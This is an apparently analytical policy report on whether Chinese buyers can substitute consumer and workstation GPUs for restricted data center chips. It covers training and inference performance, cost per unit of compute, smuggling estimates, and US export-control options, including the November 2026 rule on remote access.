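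Epoch AI calculates that training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to limit this growth soon, since developers have not yet combined all the available ways to reduce data transfer, but it doubts that the networks can attract enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. The machines that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would pay for one very large AI data center. Based on these cases, Epoch AI concludes that internet networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably won't catch up this decade.

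The forecast covers networks that have to attract other people's chips, so it has little bearing on a government or company that buys its own. Such a buyer could also link a few large sites with dedicated fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Even with fast links, moving data can limit training. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that it will hold back even data center GPUs in runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Slower chips would reach such a limit in smaller runs, since the same amount of computation takes more of them.

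### Inference on many small chips

Many inference jobs need no links between processors. If a model fits on one card, each card can run its own copy and serve different users, so a thousand cards do a thousand times the work of one. Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

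However, separate copies use up memory that could hold more users' caches. Suppose each user of a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 1 GB of cache, enough for roughly 4,000 tokens of text. When the memory is full, the chip has to read all of it to generate one more token for each user.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left for caches | 16 GB | 64 GB |
| Users at once | 16 | 64 |
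| Time to read the full memory | 17.9 ms | 23.9 ms |
| Ceiling for all users together | 896 tokens/s | 2,680 tokens/s |
| Energy per token at rated power | 0.64 joules | 0.26 joules |

The H100 has 1.9 times the memory bandwidth of the RTX 5090 gaming card but can generate three times as many tokens, because it serves more users each time it reads the model's weights. Three RTX 5090s would match its output but use about two and a half times the electricity. They could still be cheaper, since *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts an RTX 5090 at $2,000 and an H100 at more than $25,000. However, the RTX 5090's October 2026 price of over $7,000 removes most of that saving.

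A model too large for one card must be split across several linked cards. If the cards form a pipeline, only about 10 kilobytes per token cross each boundary, so bandwidth hardly matters during text generation. Delay matters more, because the model can't start on the next token until the last one has passed through every card. With eight machines connected over the internet and a delay of 20 milliseconds from each to the next, a token takes at least 160 milliseconds, which limits each user to about six tokens per second. Serving many users at once can keep the machines busy, but it doesn't raise that limit. Bandwidth does matter for long prompts. A prompt of 10,000 tokens sends about 100 MB across each boundary, which takes 0.8 seconds at one gigabit per second.

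Tensor parallelism speeds up generation for a single user because each card reads only its part of the weights, and all the cards read at once. A 64-layer model needs 128 exchanges between the cards per token. Two RTX 5090s can each read half of a 16 GB model in 4.5 milliseconds. With Nvidia's standard driver, the delays that Luo and colleagues measured would add at least 1.8 milliseconds to that time. At internet delays of 20 milliseconds per exchange, each token would take more than 2.5 seconds.

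### Failures

A large training run normally stops when any chip fails, because the others need its results to continue. Meta's Llama 3 405B run, on a cluster of H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty GPUs or memory. Matching that cluster's total speed at training arithmetic would take about 77,000 RTX 5090s. If each card failed as often as an H100, the run would stop about every 40 minutes. At ten minutes per restart, the H100 cluster would lose about 5% of its time and the gaming cards about a quarter. Cards that workshops have rebuilt from used parts might fail even more often.

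Software can reduce these losses. In the Pluralis-8B run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the system sent work to those that remained. Each stage of the model had several copies, which averaged 5% of their weights in the background every 20 steps. If some copies missed a round, the others carried on. In tests on a smaller model, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the copies took part. A worker that failed two of three rounds shut itself down. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's work on the same problem.

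This tolerance has drawbacks. A new machine usually started with outdated weights, so it spent 500 steps catching up before its work counted, which took about seven hours at the run's normal speed. Pluralis also let only its own machines calculate the averages, because a volunteer who left partway through would have held back everyone else. In the company's 2025 run, which relied more on its participants, some machines averaged with only 10% of the others in their stage.

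### Power and labor

An RTX 5090 gaming card draws up to 575 watts and an H200 up to 700, but the H200 does 4.7 times as much training arithmetic. Matching 1,000 H200s would take about 4,700 RTX 5090s, which would draw 2.7 megawatts instead of 0.7, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for one RTX 5090 costs less than 5 cents an hour, a small part of the 31 cents that Luo and colleagues estimate for owning and running it. The larger obstacle would be finding sites with four times the power supply and room for almost 600 servers instead of 125.

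Staff would also have more work. Besides modifying Nvidia's drivers, Luo and colleagues changed memory and security settings on every server and rewrote how their training program divides work among cards. Nvidia doesn't support modified drivers. On some cheaper computers, direct transfers between cards can also be slower than the standard route through main memory. Macrocosmos ran about 750 experiments over a year before Orion-100B.

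*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also lists drivers, card shape and lack of support as obstacles, but describes them as manageable with substantial engineering effort. It estimated that data center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. That estimate now looks low for the newest chips, since the B200's rated speed is 11 times that of the RTX 5090. A large Chinese company could probably afford the engineers, but as the gap widens it would need more cards, servers and electricity to keep up.

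## How much computing power consumer chips could supply to a restricted buyer

A buyer who can link thousands of gaming cards still has to find and pay for them. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) forecast how many of these cards Chinese organizations could acquire by 2035. Chinese companies have since bought cards faster than IAPS thought likely, but the cards have lost most of the price advantage that made them attractive.

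### The IAPS forecast

IAPS simulated a Chinese "stockpiler" that collects high-end consumer GPUs. It reviewed research and interviewed specialists to estimate how well the cards would work together. In the baseline scenario, the stockpiler imports cards legally but limits its purchases to avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly worked and policy on consumer GPUs changed little. In the massive investment scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily and can still buy freely. IAPS treated this as an upper bound and called it implausible because imports on that scale would probably prompt a response from BIS. In the improved enforcement scenario, the stockpiler can buy fewer cards legally and has to smuggle others.

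IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by about two thirds. At the time, developers typically trained a leading model on tens of thousands of data center GPUs. Gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as those GPUs and offered three to six times as much peak performance per dollar. However, IAPS expected them to train large models three to five times more slowly.

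IAPS estimated that a buyer with such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and within five years could train a model as large as IAPS then expected GPT-5 to be. The buyer would not keep up with the leading developers, and the stockpile would have at most a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips that China made itself. IAPS thought the supply of Chinese chips would largely determine whether anyone built such a stockpile, since a buyer with enough good domestic chips would have little reason to collect gaming cards.

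### Cards bought in 2026

Chinese technology companies bought about a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to the Financial Times. Their combined computing power depends on the mix of models, which is uncertain. A million RTX 5090 D cards would have the same total processing performance (TPP) as about 300,000 H100s, and a million RTX 5090s would have the same TPP as about 420,000. The total would be lower if the purchases included cheaper cards.

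Purchases on this scale look more like the massive investment scenario than the baseline, although they were spread across many companies and did not form a single stockpile. BIS did not respond as IAPS had expected, and Beijing imposed the only reported ban on a gaming card.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that anyone could stockpile gaming cards for large clusters. Too few exist, and a buyer becomes easier to notice as its share of them grows. The paper considers a future international agreement under which a buyer who was caught would face consequences. Journalists noticed the 2026 purchases, but buying a compliant card broke no American rule, so publicity alone could not stop the trade.

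Chinese companies were less interested in an earlier workstation card, the RTX 6000D. Tom's Hardware compared it to a modified RTX 5090 at a much higher price and blamed its lack of fast links for its poor fit with large models. (The article puts the card's memory bandwidth just under an export limit of 1.4 terabytes per second. BIS's published thresholds contain no such limit, but it would explain why Nvidia slowed the memory of the RTX 5090 D v2 to 1,344 GB/s.)

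ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards. If each card's TPP is just under 4,800, the full orders would equal about 900,000 H100s. Nvidia has warned that it might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, which would give the three companies the equivalent of 45,000 to 90,000 H100s.

### The memory shortage

Graphics cards and data center GPUs use different types of memory, but manufacturers make both from the same supply of silicon wafers. Manufacturers have moved production toward the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in data center GPUs because it is more profitable. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, AI data centers will consume about 70% of the world's main memory chips in 2026, and JP Morgan expects prices to end the year 400% higher than in 2024. The chief executive of Micron, one of three companies that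 make about 90% of these chips, expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028.

Nvidia reportedly cut shipments of its current gaming chips by 30% to 40% in the first half of 2026. A further cut of 20% to 30% was due between November and January, according to UA.News' *Nvidia will cut production of graphics processors for gaming graphics cards*, which relies on a Chinese industry forum. Nvidia has not confirmed either figure. *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia senior vice president Jeff Fisher denied that the card had been discontinued, but that high demand and the needs of AI data centers were keeping supplies tight. One card maker could not order parts for the RTX 5090 even for later delivery, according to TechRadar's *Can Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU get even more expensive?*.

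The cheapest RTX 5090 in stock in the United States cost $9,400 in October, more than four times its list price, according to a monthly TechSpot survey cited in TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026). By mid-November, the retailer Newegg was selling RTX 5090s from $6,599, with a limit of one per customer (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*). TecnoAndroid's *RTX 5090 in calo, ma costa ancora il 236% in più* puts the most recent price at 236% above list, or about $6,700. Prices of other graphics cards were still rising, by an average of 6% in November.

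Prices in China rose too. The card maker MSI raised the distributor price of its cheapest RTX 5080 from 9,999 to 11,999 yuan (about $1,800) in one week, according to Centrum.cz's *Nvidia zrušila vylepšenou RTX 5080 s 24 GB paměti*. The street price of an RTX 5090 in China is about $13,500, twice the latest American price.

### The cost of a unit of computing power

At list price, the RTX 5090 fits IAPS's estimate. It costs 30 cents per point of TPP, while an H200 costs $1.71 at the $27,000 that Nvidia was reportedly asking Chinese customers in early 2026. (The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) gives that price, along with $30,000 to $34,000 in American online shops.) The H200 therefore costs 5.7 times as much per point, but only 1.7 times as much if the RTX 5090 sells for $6,700.

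The next table adds $3,000 per gaming card and $8,000 per H200 for the rest of the server and the network. These are round guesses, but doubling the H200 figure would not make the $6,700 card cheaper than the H200 for training. The table also includes five years of electricity at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with half the chip's rated power added for cooling and other parts.

| Cost per point of TPP | RTX 5090 at $1,999 | RTX 5090 at $6,700 | RTX 5090 at $13,500 | H200 at $27,000 |
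|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | $0.30 | $1.00 | $2.01 | $1.71 |
| With server and electricity | $1.20 | $1.90 | $2.91 | $2.44 |
| Adjusted for inference | $2.05–2.58 | $3.25–4.09 | $4.98–6.27 | $2.44 |
| Adjusted for training | $2.39 | $3.80 | $5.82 | $2.44 |

The last two rows allow for lost efficiency. For inference, the adjustment comes from a study in which four RTX 4090s delivered 62% to 78% of an H100's output, although their combined TPP is a third higher. The gaming cards therefore produced about half as much per point of TPP as the H100. DCNN's *Study finds consumer GPUs can cut AI inference costs* reports that the four cards cost about half as much to run as the H100. io.net, which promoted the study, sells access to networks that include consumer hardware, so it has an interest in a favorable result. The gaming cards probably fall further behind the H200, which has faster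 memory than the H100.

The table uses the RTX 5090's halved speed for training. It leaves out time lost to slow links, which would make the gaming card look worse. Even without that loss, the RTX 5090 is cheaper than the H200 for training only if it costs less than about $2,200. The Tsinghua team's figure, which is more favorable to gaming cards, compared owned gaming cards with rented H200s.

Newer data center GPUs compare even better. In 2025 neilmovva, a commenter on a technology forum, put the price of a B200 at $30,000 to $40,000. At the middle of that range, the chip alone costs about 97 cents per point of TPP. That is slightly less per point than an RTX 5090 at $6,700, and the B200 has no reduction in its training speed.

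Smaller gaming cards offer little advantage. By Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600, so at $1,800 it costs 50 cents per point. But each card needs its own server slot, and Nvidia halves its training speed too. Under the same assumptions, the full cost for training is about $3.70 per point, almost the same as for an RTX 5090 at $6,700. The RTX 5080 also has only 16 GB of memory.

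Many Chinese buyers cannot get an H200 at $27,000, so a smuggled chip may be the more relevant comparison for them. Reported deals for 2,000 to 4,800 smuggled GPUs in China worked out at about $50,000 per chip. At that price, an H100 would cost $3.40 to $3.90 per point over five years, depending on whether the $50,000 included the server. A gaming card bought at the American price is therefore about as expensive for training as a smuggled H100, and one bought at the Chinese street price is much more expensive.

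### What a large stockpile could train

GPT-4's training took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, according to an estimate reported by The Decoder. A stock of 100,000 RTX 5090s, running at 30% of their rated training speed, would perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, the same training would take 18 days at the low end of the estimate and six months at the high end. IAPS was right that a moderate stockpile would be enough to train a model of that generation, if its owner could make the cards work together.

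The largest models of 2025 needed roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The same 100,000 cards would take two and a half years to do that much arithmetic. A million cards would take about three months, but the cards alone would draw 575 megawatts. At the failure rate of Meta's H100s, one would fail every three minutes. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so the same million cards would need 15 months to train a leading model a year later.

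### Smuggled data center GPUs

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best estimate of smuggling, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents brought into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the country's total. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, which Epoch AI measures by speed on 8-bit numbers. The chip models named in the paper's cases are all data center GPUs, so the estimate does not seem to include gaming cards.

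Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. One method started with chips that reportedly disappeared from legitimate supply chains. Known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine tenths of that. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware to a front company, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of it in China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the roughly 50,000 missing GPUs may not have gone to China.

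To estimate unreported cases, Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, allowing for a range of 10% to 80%. This produced a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, and produced a median of 700,000. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate, based partly on work by the Center for a New American Security, was 452,000. All of these figures depend heavily on guesses about hidden trade, but they all indicate that smuggling grew quickly in 2025.

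Using trade records, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 1% of the amount in the Supermicro case.

### Licensed, rented and Chinese-made computing power

The table compares the main sources in H100-equivalents. The figures cover different periods and some may overlap, so they can't be added together.

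| Source | H100-equivalents | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled data center GPUs | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Through 2025 | Estimated arrivals |
| Nvidia H20s bought legally | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 | Delivered |
| Licensed H200s | 787,000 to 1 million | 2026 | Estimated cap, with no known count of deliveries |
| Computing power rented abroad | About 700,000 | End of 2026 | Rough forecast |
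| Chinese-made AI chips | About 250,000 | 2026 | Forecast made in March |
| Gaming and workstation cards | 300,000 to 420,000 | 2026 | Reported purchases, assuming fast cards |

The H200 figure is only a ceiling. The January 2026 rule limits exports to half of American sales. The Institute for Progress calculated that this would allow between 787,000 and 1 million chips, and IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts the limit at about 890,000. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million by January. Nvidia had made about 250,000 for them by early March, then reportedly paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. It announced a restart later that month.

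Nobody seems to have published a count of the H200s that Chinese buyers have received. In November, Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* still described Nvidia as having lost access to the Chinese market, so deliveries have probably been far below the cap. IAPS calculated that 890,000 H200s would add more than 250% to China's projected processing power for 2026. That percentage makes sense only if the projection covers what China would otherwise add in a year, because 890,000 H200s are less than half of most estimates of China's existing stock.

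Chinese companies also rent GPUs in other countries, which until recently was mostly legal. Singh cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting a modest share of American cloud capacity could already add more than 60% to the computing power China owned, or more than a third of the combined total. BIS's November rule restricts such rentals, so the forecasts may now be too high.

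The table's figure for rentals is a quarter of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached that estimate by adding up supply. A companion ChinaTalk article reached about the same total from demand. It calculated that Chinese companies need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to train and run their models, then assumed that only 20% of the total is in use at any time. Assuming 40% would give 1.4 million, so the agreement between the two articles is weaker support for the estimate than it seems. ChinaTalk claims only that its estimate is right to within a factor of ten.

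Estimates of Chinese production differ even more. In March the Institute for Progress expected a million H200s to provide about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026, which implies Chinese production of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. The Financial Times later gave a figure of up to 3.5 million chips. The two estimates agree only if the average chip has about 7% of an H100's computing power. More likely, the Financial Times's count includes many small chips and production also exceeded the March forecast.

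Memory appears to be the main bottleneck. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. In SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast, Huawei's Ascend chips would need no more than 20,000 a month. Yet Epoch AI doubts that China can close the gap with Nvidia in chip volume this decade by making more memory. It also expects Nvidia's chips to keep improving faster, because Huawei lacks access to the most advanced manufacturing.

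IAPS had forecast that a stock of gaming cards would equal at most a fifth of China's domestic computing power. If the Institute for Progress was right, purchases of gaming and workstation cards in 2026 alone may have exceeded domestic production. If instead the average chip in the Financial Times count has a third of an H100's computing power, those purchases equaled about a quarter to a third of domestic production. Either way, such cards were a larger source of computing power than IAPS expected, at least for one year of severe shortage.

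### Who uses consumer chips

Small companies and university laboratories gain the most from consumer chips, because they can do useful work with a few dozen cards and have little chance of getting an H200 license or arranging a large rental abroad. Khan's *Chinese AI Startups Are Opting For GeForce RTX 4090 GPUs* reports that many Chinese startups chose the RTX 4090 over Nvidia's H20 because it offered better value. The RTX 4090 has more than twice the H20's TPP but only a quarter of its memory. Cloud platforms have also used large numbers of gaming cards with enlarged memory, according to OC3D's *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D*, so a small firm can rent one instead of buying.

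Academic researchers have similar needs. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes the RTX 4090 as common in academic laboratories, and the Tsinghua team trained a small model from scratch on only 96 RTX 5090s. Those 96 cards would cost about $640,000 at late-2026 prices, compared with about $190,000 at list price. The shortage may therefore hurt these researchers more than the export rules do.

The leading Chinese laboratories depend much less on gaming cards for training. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue said in a November 2026 post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The post is not proof, but these companies could have rented such chips abroad or used smuggled ones. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would let DeepSeek match the training speed of Colossus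 2, a data center of the American company xAI, as of March 2026. Reaching the same speed with RTX 5090s would take about 1.3 million cards, which would cost $8.9 billion at $6,700 each, compared with $7.6 billion for the H200s.

Large technology companies do gain from workstation cards, which they can use for inference while they save their data center GPUs for training.

According to procurement records analyzed by C4ADS, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had links to the government and the defense industry. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the proper credentials. The average price of about $30,000 suggests that most of the chips were data center GPUs. The number is small, partly because C4ADS counted only chips named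 in the documents, but it shows that some of these institutions did not have to rely on gaming cards.

Military users may not need many chips. IAPS cites dozens of tenders in which the Chinese military sought tools built on DeepSeek's models. A server with one gaming card and enough memory can run DeepSeek-R1 for a single user, so a military institute could run or adapt an existing model with a few gaming cards, even at $13,500 each.

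## Ways to tighten the restrictions, and what each would cost

No export rule is likely to keep a few gaming cards away from a Chinese military institute, because a traveler can carry them in a suitcase. Rules could do more about purchases of thousands or millions of cards. The US government could apply its chip limits to consumer products, screen buyers more carefully, make chipmakers build limits into their products, or regulate data centers, the option it chose in November 2026.

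### Applying the chip limits to consumer products

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could drop the distinction between data center chips and other chips. Its thresholds for performance density would then apply to gaming cards, and none of them could use license exception NAC, which requires only a notice. The table shows the effect on some of Nvidia's current cards, calculated from the company's specifications.

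| Card | TPP | Performance density | Class now | Class without the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | 1,518 | 8.4 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 7.5 | Outside 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 9.5 | Outside 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 6.3 | Outside 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 3A090.a, eligible for NAC | 3A090.a, full license |

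The RTX 5070 went on sale in 2025 at $549, so the change would affect ordinary gamers as well as buyers of the most expensive cards. It would eventually cover cheaper cards too unless BIS kept raising the thresholds.

The largest cost would come from restricting workstation cards, which have the same exemption. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered $35 billion worth of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500. If that card uses the same chip as the RTX 5090, as its number of cores suggests, its density is about 6.4 and it would fall under 3A090.a. Nvidia has said it might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, so its immediate loss would be $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion. It could probably recover much of that by selling the chips elsewhere, since American shops charge more than three times the list price for an RTX 5090. The loss would grow once the memory shortage ended.

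Stricter limits would still leave gaps. Workshops in China already convert the RTX 5060 Ti for servers, and BIS would still score each chip separately, no matter how many a buyer combined. The limits would not affect the roughly one million cards that Chinese companies bought in 2026. Some new cards would also reach China illegally, as data center GPUs have despite a full license requirement.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that forecast how many gaming cards China could stockpile, advised BIS to keep the distinction for now, though it did not consider the cards harmless. IAPS argued that chip designers can easily work around a precise technical limit, and it knew of no proposed definition that would hold up. It wanted BIS to monitor sales of consumer cards and eventually replace the distinction with a technical test.

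*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the 2025 paper on a possible international agreement, makes a broader case for exempting consumer GPUs. It proposes that AI chips carry secure hardware that checks whether their owners are following agreed rules. Consumer GPUs could go without this hardware, it argues, because anyone is unlikely to gather enough of them unnoticed.

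Both positions depend on someone responding when purchases grow, but BIS did not change its limits on consumer chips during the buying of 2026. The exemption is easier to defend if the aim is to keep China from training the largest models than if it is to limit inference. A million RTX 5090s would take months to do the computation needed to train one leading model of 2025, but each card can run inference on its own.

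As a compromise, IAPS also proposed that BIS refuse license exceptions for any future consumer GPU highly suitable for large AI jobs. That would have little effect today, because a card needs an exception only if its TPP is at least 4,800, and Nvidia has designed its gaming cards for China to stay below that. BIS could instead limit memory bandwidth, as it does in its policy for licensing the H200. Workshops can double a card's memory capacity, but they can't easily increase its bandwidth, because the processor fixes the width of the memory connection.

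The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that broad chip controls help Chinese competitors grow. This risk is smaller for gaming cards than for CPUs, because Chinese graphics cards are still far slower than Nvidia's. The Chinese government also pushes companies toward domestic chips regardless of US policy, and has reportedly banned one of Nvidia's gaming cards. US restrictions would speed up that shift, but Chinese suppliers would gain many customers anyway.

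### Screening buyers

Another approach would be to refuse particular customers and leave most sales open. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions it considers a security risk. A seller generally needs a license to send them any American product, including an ordinary gaming card, and BIS normally refuses to grant one. IAPS recommended denying license exceptions to listed organizations and to others closely tied to them through ownership or partnerships.

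Those ties matter because a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organizations, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). BIS also told exporters to treat a significant minority stake held by a listed organization as a warning sign. It suspended the rule six weeks later, during a trade truce with China. BIS (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, unless extended.

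A list would catch open purchases by military institutes and known suppliers of the Chinese armed forces. It would not stop the RTX PRO 5500 orders unless BIS listed the companies that placed them. Buyers can also easily avoid a list by using an intermediary, as shown by the university purchases that C4ADS documented.

IAPS therefore wanted sellers to do more of the checking. It proposed that BIS grant license exceptions only to exporters that commit to checking their customers. It also proposed that GPU makers avoid distributors whose cards might end up in data centers, void the warranties of cards used there, and stop supporting them. A handful of American companies dominate the market, so BIS would have few firms to supervise.

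But those firms rarely deal directly with the people who use their cards. Nvidia sells gaming chips to card makers, which sell cards to distributors, which sell to shops. An order for 5,000 cards should prompt questions, but 5,000 single-card orders look like ordinary business. In 1999 John Hamre, then deputy defense secretary, described the same problem with mass-market computers. An RTX 5090 also sells for about twice as much in China as in the United States, which encourages resale. Losing the warranty would do little to deter a workshop that removes the processor from its original board.

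Penalties can make large companies careful. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines worth $126 million through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS said this was the maximum penalty the law allowed. Cadence, which makes chip design software, paid BIS $95 million after employees of its Chinese subsidiary knowingly supplied organizations that develop supercomputers for China's military. But a small reseller may have few assets to seize, and one in China is mostly beyond the reach of American courts.

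Screening would cost chipmakers much less than a ban, and exporters, distributors and BIS would do most of the work. IAPS described BIS as understaffed and dependent on outdated tools, and urged Congress to approve the $223 million the agency had requested for 2025, up from $191 million. A license condition published in the Federal Register (2026) requires Chinese buyers of the H200 to screen their users. BIS could extend that condition to expensive workstation cards, but it would first have to require licenses for them, because it can't attach license conditions to a sale that needs no license.

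### Limits on linking chips

Chipmakers could also sell chips that work normally on their own but poorly in large groups. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested a version of this, with groups of up to 256 accelerators and a cap of 1 GB/s on communication outside each group.

New training methods would make such a cap less effective. Suppose several groups of 256 H200s train a 7-billion-parameter model together. Averaging the gradients requires each group to send up to 28 GB, which takes 28 seconds at 1 GB/s, while the arithmetic for each step takes about 1.6 seconds. The groups would be idle about 95% of the time. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published a month after the BIS request, they could average only once every 500 steps, and communication would add less than 0.06 seconds per step, with some loss of quality. The cap would have to be much lower to prevent this,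 and compression could partly offset even a lower cap.

Another problem is that gaming cards have no separate link to restrict. They exchange data with each other through the same slot that brings in game textures and model weights from the rest of the computer. Software limits are also weak, since the Tsinghua team removed the one in Nvidia's driver. Even a perfect cap on data exchange between cards would not restrict inference with a model that fits on one card.

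Nvidia has tried once before to stop gaming cards from doing a particular job. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the card's mining speed. Miners had been buying up gaming cards, and Nvidia wanted to keep some for gamers and sell miners a separate line of processors. A month later Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver without the limit. It revised the cards and added similar limits to other models, but by May 2022 mining software could run those cards at full speed.

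AI would be harder to detect than mining. The mining limiter only had to recognize one well-known calculation, but an AI limiter would have to distinguish AI work from games, which also use neural networks to sharpen images and generate frames. Chinese AI companies also have more money and skilled engineers to get around a limiter than most miners did. Nvidia can avoid the detection problem by slowing a type of arithmetic for everyone, as it does with the matrix units of the RTX 5090 D. This is simpler to enforce, but it also slows legitimate AI work on every card.

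### Location checks and the bills in Congress

A location check would help the maker or the government find out when a chip sold to a company in Malaysia, for example, had moved to China, without slowing the chip. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in the processor and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 100 kilometers. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometers of it. An answer from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 45 milliseconds.

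The owner can add a delay to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method is too imprecise to distinguish neighboring places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, and it fails if someone copies the key out of the chip. A workshop that moves a processor to a new board would move the key too, so a conversion alone would not defeat the check.

In December 2025, Nvidia described similar software that data center customers could choose to install to monitor their GPUs. It could estimate location partly from communication delays, and Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips. The software can help an honest operator notice missing chips, but it is optional, and a smuggler would not install it.

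As introduced in both houses of Congress in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require location checks for chips in 3A090 and products that contain them. An RTX 5090 would therefore need a location check, but an RTX 5090 D would not. Location checks are mainly useful against the smuggling of data center GPUs, and do nothing about cards that Chinese companies buy legally.

The SIA (2026) opposes the bill. Its president, John Neuffer, objected to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could weaken global trust in American chips. The group represents the companies that would pay for the new features, but the concern about trust has some basis. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features, but the accusation gave Beijing another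 argument for domestic chips.

In November 2026 senators were also considering bills to let Congress review licenses for AI chip sales to China and to press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

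### The data center rule of November 2026

The four rules or proposals above all concern the sale or design of chips. But a Chinese company can use chips without ever owning them, by renting computing power from a data center in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, restricts such rentals. (Following an executive order, it calls AI "Super Intelligence," or SI.)

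Under the rule, a company needs a license to supply controlled AI chips if it knows they are going to a data center that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP." Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or a parent with headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of the individual chips:

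aggregate TPP = TPP₁ + TPP₂ + … + TPPₙ

Linked data centers count as one if they share resources and balance work between them, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several connected sites. The table shows how many chips it takes to exceed the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is the source of the figures for the data center GPUs.

| Chip | TPP | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
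|---|---|---|
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
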